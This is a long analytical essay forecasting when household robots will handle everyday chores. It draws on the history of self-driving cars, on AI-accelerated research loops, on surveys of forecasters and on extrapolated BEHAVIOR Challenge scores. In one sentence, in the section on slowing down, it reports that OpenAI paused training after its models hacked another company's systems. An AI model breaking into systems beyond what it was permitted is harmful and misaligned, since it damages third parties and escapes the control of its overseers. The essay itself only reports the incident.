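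Once its cars were dependable, Waymo expanded at a steady, gradual pace. Five years after the Phoenix opening, it had about 2,500 cars in five American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The technology did work, despite sceptics' doubts that it ever would, but most predictions of when it would arrive were wrong.

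The delay depends on where one starts counting. Waymo made its first trip on public roads without a driver in 2015, five years before the public service. If Figure's unassisted attempts in rented homes are equivalent to that trip, the same interval would lead to 2031. If they are more like Google's early tests in 2009, the interval would be eleven years and lead to 2037. The comparison with 2009 seems closer because Figure's robot still fails so often, but one technology's history isn't enough to establish either date.

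There are good reasons to expect home robots to take less time than self-driving cars did. A robot folding towels can usually stop when it is confused, which a car at 60 miles an hour can't do. It can then ask for help, and at worst the towel stays unfolded. A maker can also sell a robot that does only laundry, while a car that handles everything except left turns is no use as a taxi. And home robots start with pretrained networks that developers of self-driving cars didn't have in 2009.

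Asking for help has already been important for Waymo. When one of its cars is unsure, it can ask a remote worker a question and then continue driving itself. This takes far less human labour than having the worker steer, but it works only if the questions don't all arrive at once. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, many cars asked for confirmation at the same time, and some blocked the streets while they waited. A faulty software update could similarly cause a whole fleet of home robots to ask for help at once.

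The case for a slower path is that homes are harder for machines than roads. Roads have lane markings, standard signs and laws that most drivers follow, and Waymo maps its streets beforehand. A robot can map a kitchen too, but people move things around in it during the day. In The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*, Sanjay Sarma, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that home robots need more dexterity and sensitivity than factory robots do, and must adapt to conditions that keep changing.

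A self-driving car also has to choose only a direction and a speed, and it tries to avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to handle objects constantly. The robot must scrub a baking tray hard and a wine glass gently, and it has hundreds of such tasks to learn where a car has one. Stopping isn't always safe for the robot either, for instance when oil is heating on the hob or when it is halfway down the stairs with a laundry basket.

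On balance, the comparison with self-driving cars supports an early date for a robot that asks for help and does only a few chores where mistakes do little harm. It gives little support to an early date for a robot that can be left alone with the whole house, because that robot would face the same long series of rare situations that delayed the cars and would also have to handle objects.

### Being able to do it and being bought

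Robots can become capable of housework years before or after they become common in homes. A robot could match an adult at housework in 2030 and still be rare in 2035 because it costs too much or nobody will insure it. Families can also buy robots that don't yet do much, as the first NEO customers will. A forecast of everyday competence is about what robots can do, so sales figures are only indirect evidence.

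A humanoid robot can succeed in a trial and still be far from dependable work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but only a few thousand are really working. It also reports that Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, had revenue of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026, although nine facilities had committed to its robots.

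Industry estimates often reflect price as well as capability. Jianghao Huo, who leads home robotics at Dreame, a Chinese company better known for robot vacuums, told Bloomberg that large-scale use of humanoids in homes is more than two to three years away, partly because costs must come down. A capable but expensive robot could arrive sooner without contradicting her estimate.

Meanwhile, Dreame is trying simpler machines. In September it showed a one-armed wheeled robot that sorts laundry by fabric and colour, loads and unloads the washer, and puts the clothes away. Several such machines could take over much of a household's work without any of them having everyday competence. That would make life easier for families but give them less reason to buy a general robot.

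The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* argues that building robots in volume is a known engineering problem, but that no manufacturer has yet shown that a robot can do varied chores well enough for people to pay $20,000 for it. A robot could be worth that much to someone who can't bend down to a washing machine, even if it's worth almost nothing to someone who doesn't mind doing laundry.

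Liability is simpler for a cleaning service than for a robot that a family owns. If Gatsby's robot floods a bathroom, the customer can take the complaint to Gatsby. With an owned robot, the fault might lie with the manufacturer's software, a remote expert, or the owner who told it to clean around a loose pipe. Insurers will want failure records before they set a price, and those records come only from robots in use. These problems may favour renting robots by the visit at first.

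Trust in a home robot depends on privacy as well as on how often the robot fails. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner took photographs in people's homes to train its software. SMARTmania recounts that contract workers in Venezuela who labelled the images shared some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to data collection, and the companies said that the sharing broke their contracts. A humanoid's cameras capture more of a home than a vacuum cleaner's do, from adult eye level, and a stranger is sometimes looking through them.

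One bad accident can also undo years of a company's work. In October 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo continued to expand, so the public didn't reject driverless cars altogether. A home robot that scalds a child could do similar damage to its maker, even if the company's robots had made thousands of beds without trouble.

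## Whether AI could speed up the remaining work

Public driverless taxis arrived 25 years after a minivan steered itself most of the way to San Diego. Home robots could take much less time if AI now does part of the engineering, and forecasts that extend the past pace of robotics would predict too late a date. This speedup is the last premise of the argument for a near date.

AI could speed up the work through three loops. In each one, the output helps to make more of the same output.

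| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | What limits the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI | Models, researchers, computing power | Better models | Experiments, computing power, human review |
| AI trains robots | Models, simulators, records of failures | Demonstrations, rewards, practice scenes | Cost, and how closely the simulator matches a real home |
| Robots build robots | Robots, parts, factories | More robots | Supply of parts, precision, demand |

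### AI that improves AI

A language model can write the code for an experiment, run it and read the results. Researchers use those results to build the next model, which should be better at running experiments. Better language models also improve robots, because developers base robots' planners and most of their policies on them.

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one below the top, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Business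 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. No standard method exists for comparing laboratories.

AI's share of the work also differs from the resulting gain in research speed. If the tasks that Claude led had once filled 26% of everyone's hours and now took no time, research would go about 35% faster, not counting Claude's help with other tasks. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August. Yet Anthropic said in that month's risk report that AI made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers.

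People still have to check AI's output, which is one limit on how much it could speed up the remaining work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

Agents may also take the easy gains first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement took them 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions.

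That contest had few easy improvements left, but robotics software probably has more. For example, Larchenko and colleagues cut the time for a batch of simulated tests from 58 minutes to 34, mostly by stopping the simulators from competing for the same processor. Agents could find many improvements like this, which would help robotics teams even if the agents had no deep ideas about movement.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

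Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In simplified form, their condition is

r × g × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
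- g is the proportional gain in research productivity when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- c is the number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The estimate is 6.5.

So g has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate its actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with a model from early 2025 that scores 16 points lower. Over roughly that period, AI went from having no clear benefit for Anthropic's staff to making them, by their own account, four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. For g to reach 15%, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

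The fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. However, g seems to be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. In a METR commentary, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

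If AI lets researchers do ten years of work in five, that may be enough to produce a household robot by 2031. This doesn't require a self-sustaining loop of AI progress. Below the threshold for such a loop, AI still speeds up research, but companies have to keep adding people and chips to maintain the pace.

The larger doubt is whether faster AI research would produce better robots. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones needed in the rest of the economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve at such tasks long before it improves at housework. But progress could carry over if agents discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues mention. That would directly reduce the shortage of robot data.

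Loops that involve hardware are also slower to repeat. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before a better system makes research more productive. If each round of a loop makes the work 2% faster, weekly rounds would make it about 2.8 times as fast after a year. If each round took six months because engineers had to build a new hand and wear it out, the work would be only 4% faster after a year.

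### AI that trains robots

AI can also produce the data that robots learn from. Robots need many examples of recovering from mistakes, and the demonstrations for the BEHAVIOR Challenge contained almost none. One failed grasp often ruined a whole attempt. Larchenko and colleagues had saved the simulator's state throughout their robot's failures, so they could go back to just before a mistake and try to produce the missing examples.

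The team first had coding agents write recovery recipes from simple steps such as approach, grasp, rotate and release. For turning on a radio, the extra data raised the success rate of a policy trained for that task from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But writing and checking recipes for new tasks took too long to run without people. The team also had people take over by teleoperation after a failure. On a coffee-making task, this raised partial credit from 0.267 to 0.367, though the improvement could be due to chance.

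GPT-6 Astra did better. The team found that, with modest human oversight, Astra could turn nearly every failure into a 15- to 30-second task with a goal the simulator could check, such as grasping a particular object. Astra solved all of these tasks that the team tried. This is encouraging because, although Astra had often failed at whole chores, a policy might need only the short recoveries.

The team ran out of time to train its policy on the data, so the experiment shows that Astra can produce the data but not that it improves a policy. The benefit may also shrink as policies get better. During the main training run, the policy closed most of the gap that the recipes and human corrections were meant to close.

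Cost is another limit. At $20 an hour, the contest's 20,000 human demonstrations would cost about $39,000 in wages. Having Astra attempt 20,000 whole chores at $30 each would cost $600,000, and many attempts would fail. Short recoveries should be cheaper, and prices may fall, but for now AI's advantage is that a company can run thousands of copies at once without hiring anyone.

Simulating a household is also slower than simulating a backflip. Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one graphics processor, and together they were only 11% faster than real time. Going faster required renting more machines. Eight machines ran 1,000 attempts at household chores in about 20 hours for around $300. A real robot working at the speed of a teleoperator would need 100 hours, plus someone to reset the kitchen after each attempt.

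All of this depends on the simulator matching the real robot. Earlier in the project, Astra had practised with a lighter robot base and different cameras, and what it learned didn't transfer to the official version, even though both were simulations. A real kitchen differs from a simulated one in many more ways. Rewards are also harder to assign in a real kitchen. The simulation data shows whether the fridge door is shut, but in a home a person or another model has to judge that from camera images, and a robot can learn to do things that only look right.

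The evidence therefore supports the view that AI speeds up robot training, though the speed-up has not been measured. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a policy, one with Astra's recoveries and one without, and compare them on a physical robot.

### Robots that build robots

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. According to Hindustan Times, he reasons that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. The newspaper says the forecast depends on robot models advancing as language models have.

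The argument depends mostly on reliability. Google DeepMind's robot arms still failed at a precise insertion about one time in ten, and assembling a robot takes many such steps. Chaining steps together is also unsolved, since the company's planner scored 74% even when a person carried out the movements.

Still, a factory is a much easier place for a robot to work than a home, because engineers can fix every part in place and check each step automatically. A robot might assemble other robots in two years but be unable to tidy a stranger's bedroom. Gajewski's forecast could come true without bringing everyday competence much closer.

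It would also increase production less than it might seem. Suppose a robot took 50 hours to assemble another from finished parts and worked 100 hours a week. Each robot could then build two more every week, and the fleet would triple weekly. Suppliers could not increase their output of motors, batteries and chips nearly that fast, so production would grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part. To escape that limit, robots would have to make the parts as well, and then the machines that make the parts.

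Production is growing quickly even without this. Counterpoint's figures imply that humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, to more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. After three more years at that pace, half-yearly shipments would reach about 1.4 million. Growth from such a small base rarely lasts that long, but the increase so far suggests that assembly labour is not the main obstacle. Free assembly might not reduce the price much either. If assembly accounted for a tenth of the price of a $20,000 robot, the robot would still cost $18,000 without it.

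More robots would also record more data. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would record about twice as many hours as Figure's contributors were uploading in October, if companies could find useful and varied work for them.

### What a tenfold speed-up would do

Suppose everyday competence is ten years away at the present pace. Half of that time is physical testing that AI can't shorten, and the other half is research and programming. If AI makes the second half ten times faster, the total is

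5 + 5/10 = 5.5 years

Even infinitely fast AI would leave five years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the gain for the whole job. The split is made up, but it shows why physical testing matters so much:

| Physical testing | Other work at today's speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.5 years |
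| 2 years | 7 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

Cutting the testing to two years and doubling the speed of everything else gives an earlier date than speeding up everything else tenfold without shortening the testing. The calculation assumes that the testing and the other work happen one after the other. In practice, companies can write software while they test hands, so the total could be shorter.

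Larger fleets of robots can shorten tests that need many attempts, such as showing that a robot rarely injures anyone. Simulation can replace some of these attempts where it is accurate enough, and AI can help engineers choose the most informative attempts to run on real machines.

Wear tests are hard to speed up. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, the test takes about 231 days. Testing 100 wires at once shows how much they vary, but it doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can bend the wires faster, though the extra heat may change the result.

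Companies and governments can also decide to go more slowly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while President Trump rejected new rules. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

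A pause in training large models would delay better planning software, but robot makers could continue to record chores and test how long robot hands last. If physical testing takes longest, a six-month pause might not delay household robots at all. A pause in home trials after a serious accident would delay them, because home trials are the part of the work that AI is least able to speed up.

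## What forecasters predict, and how they reach their dates

The best-known forecasts are for AI that can do research or office work, and only a few forecasters have put a date on housework. Some forecasters average the answers of thousands of researchers, others extend a trend, and a few give their own judgement. Most published forecasts leave out home trials and wear tests, which may take longer than any other part of development.

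### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This only has to be feasible, even if nobody is using the machines yet. "Every task" includes heart surgery as well as making beds, so everyday competence should come no later than high-level machine intelligence and might come much earlier.

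*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combines many survey answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered this question, and the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

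A similar question asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates are much later:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The first date for occupations, 122 years after the survey, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

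The researchers collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so the respondents had not seen Helix 2.5 make a bed or GPT-6 Astra control a robot. About 10% of the people invited replied. As Portfolio notes, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. None of the six conferences and journals specialises in robotics, so many respondents may never have worked with a robot.

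A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the 2024 dates for tasks and occupations are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possibility they suggest is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, the later date would be more relevant to housework.

The respondents' other answers count against that suggestion. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientists, healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in the arts and media. If they had thought physical work was the main obstacle, they would more likely have named manual jobs such as plumbing.

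The wording of a single question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance, and their combined answer for every task was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, such as 20 years ahead, and their combined answer was 34 years away. The published date weights the two versions equally, but nobody knows which is more accurate. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13 years by which developments in AI moved the date between 2022 and 2023.

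Even that 13-year move is odd, because the dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since a few of the hardest tasks could delay the date for all tasks. But in the year after ChatGPT came out, respondents seem to have changed their general view of AI far more than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

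The forecasts for specific tasks are more useful for housework. In 2023 the respondents gave at least an even chance that folding laundry would be feasible within ten years (by 2033). They expected a robot that could install the electrical wiring in a new home to take 17 years (until 2040). "Feasible" means one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to, so laundry folding could be feasible in 2033 even if nobody had built a robot to do it.

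A much smaller poll gives far earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI exists or will exist within five years. But 52.4% of all respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. The definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks, so none of these answers is about robots.

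### The share of housework that machines could do

One study asked about housework directly. In 2023 researchers from the University of Oxford and Ochanomizu University in Tokyo published estimates from 65 AI experts, who considered 17 household tasks. On average, the experts thought that 39% of this work would be automatable within ten years. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* gives figures for individual tasks:

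| Task | Automatable within ten years |
|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 59.3% |
| Other shopping | 50.2% |
| Washing dishes | 46.8% |
| Cleaning | 46.1% |
| Cooking | 46.0% |
| Ironing | 43.5% |
| Laundry | 42.9% |
| Gardening | 39.6% |
| Accompanying children outside | 23.5% |
| Looking after children at home | 20.7% |

The researchers asked experts how much automation could reduce the time people now spend on each task. The Star wrongly presents the resulting percentages as the share of experts who think robots will be able to do each task. Correctly read, the figure for dishes means a family would spend a little over half as long on them as it does now. A family that does two hours of housework a day would save about 47 minutes at the overall average of 39%.

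Some of that saving may not need a robot. Grocery shopping probably ranks first because software can choose the food and a shop can deliver it. For chores that require handling objects, the experts expected machines to take over somewhat less than half the work by 2033. This is much more cautious than a forecast of everyday competence by 2031, even though the experts did not have to consider what the machines would cost.

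The 29 experts in Britain expected 42% of the work to be automatable, and the 36 in Japan expected 36%. With so few experts, this is weak evidence of a real difference between the countries. The childcare figures are more informative because they are about half those for cleaning. A forecast that a robot will "run the household" is much harder to meet if that includes looking after a young child.

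### A panel forecast and its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts along with superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute asked them whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when.

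AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

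These dates are earlier than they would be without the condition. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% probability that the condition is met lowers these to roughly 40% and 60%, which puts an even chance without the condition somewhere around 2057. This is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people.

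The definition makes the forecast hard to apply to housework, because it sets the standard at the 90th percentile of professionals, well above everyday competence, and leaves out physical work. A robot could load dishwashers dependably years before any AI could outperform nearly every lawyer and architect, or years after.

The gap between the dates for Metaculus's two AGI questions doesn't show how much extra time forecasters allow for a robot to build a model Ferrari. Only the harder question includes that task, but it also has a tougher conversation test and a programming test.

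### How AI Futures keeps changing its date

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, builds mathematical models of AI progress and publishes regular updates. Its forecasts are among the most influential near-term ones, and they have moved in both directions:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027, with superintelligence later that year |
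| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's own date is "around 2030", and the model gives 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that when the group published the 2027 scenario, its dates were already later than 2027.

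Until this year the group relied mainly on METR's time horizons. It chose a horizon that it thought would indicate an automated coder, then extended the trend to that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give several reasons for their earlier date in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that horizons were doubling faster; Kokotajlo's estimate was about every four months. He also lowered the horizon he thought was necessary, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly six months.

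Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, since perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast now and the doubling time is six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. The forecaster extends the curve until it reaches the uplift expected from an automated coder.

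The November forecast followed a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

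They then extended the new data in several ways. Using self-reported productivity gains, they got a date of mid-2028 for a superhuman researcher. Using Anthropic's figures for the share of its work that AI leads, they got late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on data from one company. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or its staff overestimate their gains, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

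Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He thinks many people are reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months ago.

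Other forecasters of knowledge work expect progress to take much longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level.

None of these milestones includes household robots, so someone who accepts the AI Futures date but thinks most of the remaining work on robots is physical testing can still expect them in the mid-2030s.

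### Dates for robots in homes

Sergey Levine's forecast addresses everyday competence most directly. In a 2025 interview, he gave a median estimate of about five years, or around 2030, for a robot that could run a household entirely on its own. That means he sees an even chance that it will take longer. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, so he has a financial interest in optimism.

Companies usually give dates for products instead. 1X promised to deliver the first NEO robots in 2026, which it could have done with robots that relied on a remote operator for most chores. Elon Musk wrote in July 2024 that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. Tesla has since moved deliveries to late 2027. Those dates concern how many robots Tesla can make and sell, so meeting them would not have shown that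 a robot could manage an unfamiliar kitchen.

Rodney Brooks expects a much longer wait. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, mostly in the form "no earlier than". He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not exist as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030 or as an affordable one before 2035. This prediction covers only moving around the house. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would be widely available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

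Brooks and Levine disagree less about the dates than their reputations suggest. A robot that runs a household in 2030 would just fit Brooks's earliest dates for an expensive product and for dexterous hands. But Levine considers 2030 about as likely as not, while Brooks considers it the earliest plausible date. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks expected that in 15 years today's humanoids would be long gone, after investors had lost a lot of money on them.

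### Ninety-eight per cent of the way to AGI

Alan D. Thompson publishes a percentage instead of forecasting a date for AGI, which he defines to include physical tasks. The percentage reached 98% in July 2026, and his readers naturally take that to mean AGI is nearly here.

Thompson raises the number when he decides that an announcement is important enough. He set out some milestones in advance: about 50% for models that are honest and grounded in fact, about 60% for a language model in a body that can move and handle things, and about 80% for making coffee in an unfamiliar house. But the announcements that took the countdown past 60% and 80% had little to do with robots. It passed 60% in December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra did well on a written exam, and 80% in September 2024 because of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Earlier that September, Thompson had logged a video of NEO making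 coffee, with a question mark after part of the claim, and had given it no points.

He has been stricter with the final milestone. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, he added one point, but he noted that the robot screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, and he left the furniture-assembly test open. That was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his February 2025 comment that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid bodies were combined.

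The countdown rose from 55% to 90% in the 17 months to February 2025, then by eight points in the next 17 months, to July 2026. Robots improved more in the later period, so the slower rise probably comes from the scale itself. With only ten points left after February 2025, the countdown's author had to give each new result fewer points.

This is why a percentage can't be turned into a date. The scale doesn't ensure that each point is equally difficult or takes equally long. At eight points in 17 months, the last two would take a little over four months, which would mean AGI by the end of 2026. But if those two include assembling furniture as reliably as a typical person, they could take longer than the previous twenty.

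Several of Thompson's readers tried to work out a date anyway in 2023, by extending his percentages to 100%:

| Extrapolation made in | Date for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | January 2025 | 88% |
| June 2023 | July 2025 | 94% |
| October 2023 | July 2026 | 98% |

Another reader, using a more conservative curve in July 2023, got October 2026. The third extrapolation missed by only two points, which is impressive as a forecast of how many points Thompson would award in his countdown. But whatever the countdown's score, no robot could yet meet his furniture test in July 2026.

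### Extending the BEHAVIOR scores

Scores on a fixed set of chores are a better basis for extrapolation than the countdown because their meaning is clearer. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of simulated chores, one team's policy won in 2025 with a partial-credit score of 0.260, and the team's new version scored 0.371 on the same 50 tasks a year later.

A straight line would add 0.111 a year and pass 1.0, which is impossible, in under six years. Forecasters often avoid this by extending the *odds*, the ratio of success to failure, or their logarithm, known as the log-odds. A score of p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the policy's odds rose from 0.351 to 0.590, or by a factor of 1.68. Suppose the odds keep growing by that factor every year. A score of 0.95 has odds of 19, so the time to reach it is

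t = ln(19 / 0.590) / ln(1.68) ≈ 3.47 / 0.518 ≈ 6.7 years

That would be about the middle of 2033. On the 14 tasks where the team used GPT-6 Astra, it averaged 0.639 and the policy averaged 0.108. On the same scale, Astra's odds were about 14.6 times the policy's. At the policy's pace of improvement, a gain that large would take about 5.2 years.

The team picked those 14 tasks partly because Astra did well on them. Astra's advantage on them is also a difference between two systems in the same year, so there is no reason to expect a similar gain every year. For both reasons, subtracting one figure from the other does not show that Astra leaves only a year and a half to go.

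The choice of scores matters even more than the choice of curve. Another reasonable approach is to follow the best entry in each contest instead of one team:

| Scores compared | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly growth in odds | Years from 2026 to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team's policy, partial credit | 0.260 | 0.371 | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Winning entry, partial credit | 0.260 | 0.683 | 6.1 times | 1.2 |
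| Winning entry, full-task success | 12.4% | 48.2% | 6.6 times | 1.6 |

By this method, the winner would fully complete 95% of its chores in the first half of 2028. The comparison isn't exact because the 2026 contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and a tighter time limit, though both changes should have made it harder. One team's policy is too narrow a measure of the field, but the jump between two winners may include one-time improvements, such as switching to a better kind of model. Each line has only two points, which is too few to show which rate will last.

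None of these dates is a forecast for real homes, even if the trends continue. The policies had 200 demonstrations of every chore in the contest, and a household would soon ask for a chore that wasn't in it. The simulator leaves out worn robot fingers, flat batteries and people who walk into the robot's path. Astra's slow, expensive attempts also relied on a kind of practice that isn't possible in a real kitchen.

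The target is also too low. On a chore with nine goals, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the robot would average 0.95 in partial credit but finish the whole chore only 63% of the time. If the odds of full-task success kept growing at the winners' rate, going from 95% to 99% would take less than a year. The history of self-driving cars suggests that the last few per cent could take longer, because the remaining failures tend to be rare cases that earlier improvements didn't fix.

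The extrapolations can be used to test a claim about the near date. If the best score in the 2027 contest is below 0.75, the fast lines will already have proved wrong. If it is above 0.9, the line that reaches 2033 will look much too slow, at least for simulated chores.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The 2016 survey is especially useful for checking forecasters' track record because the same group of AI researchers predicted dates for both household and language tasks. They expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022. Weller and Gould list some of the other dates in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*. The table also includes two predictions by individuals.

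| Prediction | Made | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Late |
| Translating better than people | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Writing better high-school essays than people | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Driving trucks | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Performing surgery | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Terence Tao: no AI gold at the 2025 maths olympiad | June 2025 | July 2025 | Wrong |
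| Musk: high production of Optimus for other companies | July 2024 | 2026 | Late |

Language models were writing good school essays by 2023, before robots had mastered folding laundry. The researchers had expected machines to fold laundry about four years before they could write a good essay. In September 2026, Figure's robot still needed more than five minutes to fold four towels, and it finished the towel chore in only 62% of attempts. A shop employee folds much faster, even with shirts, which are harder.

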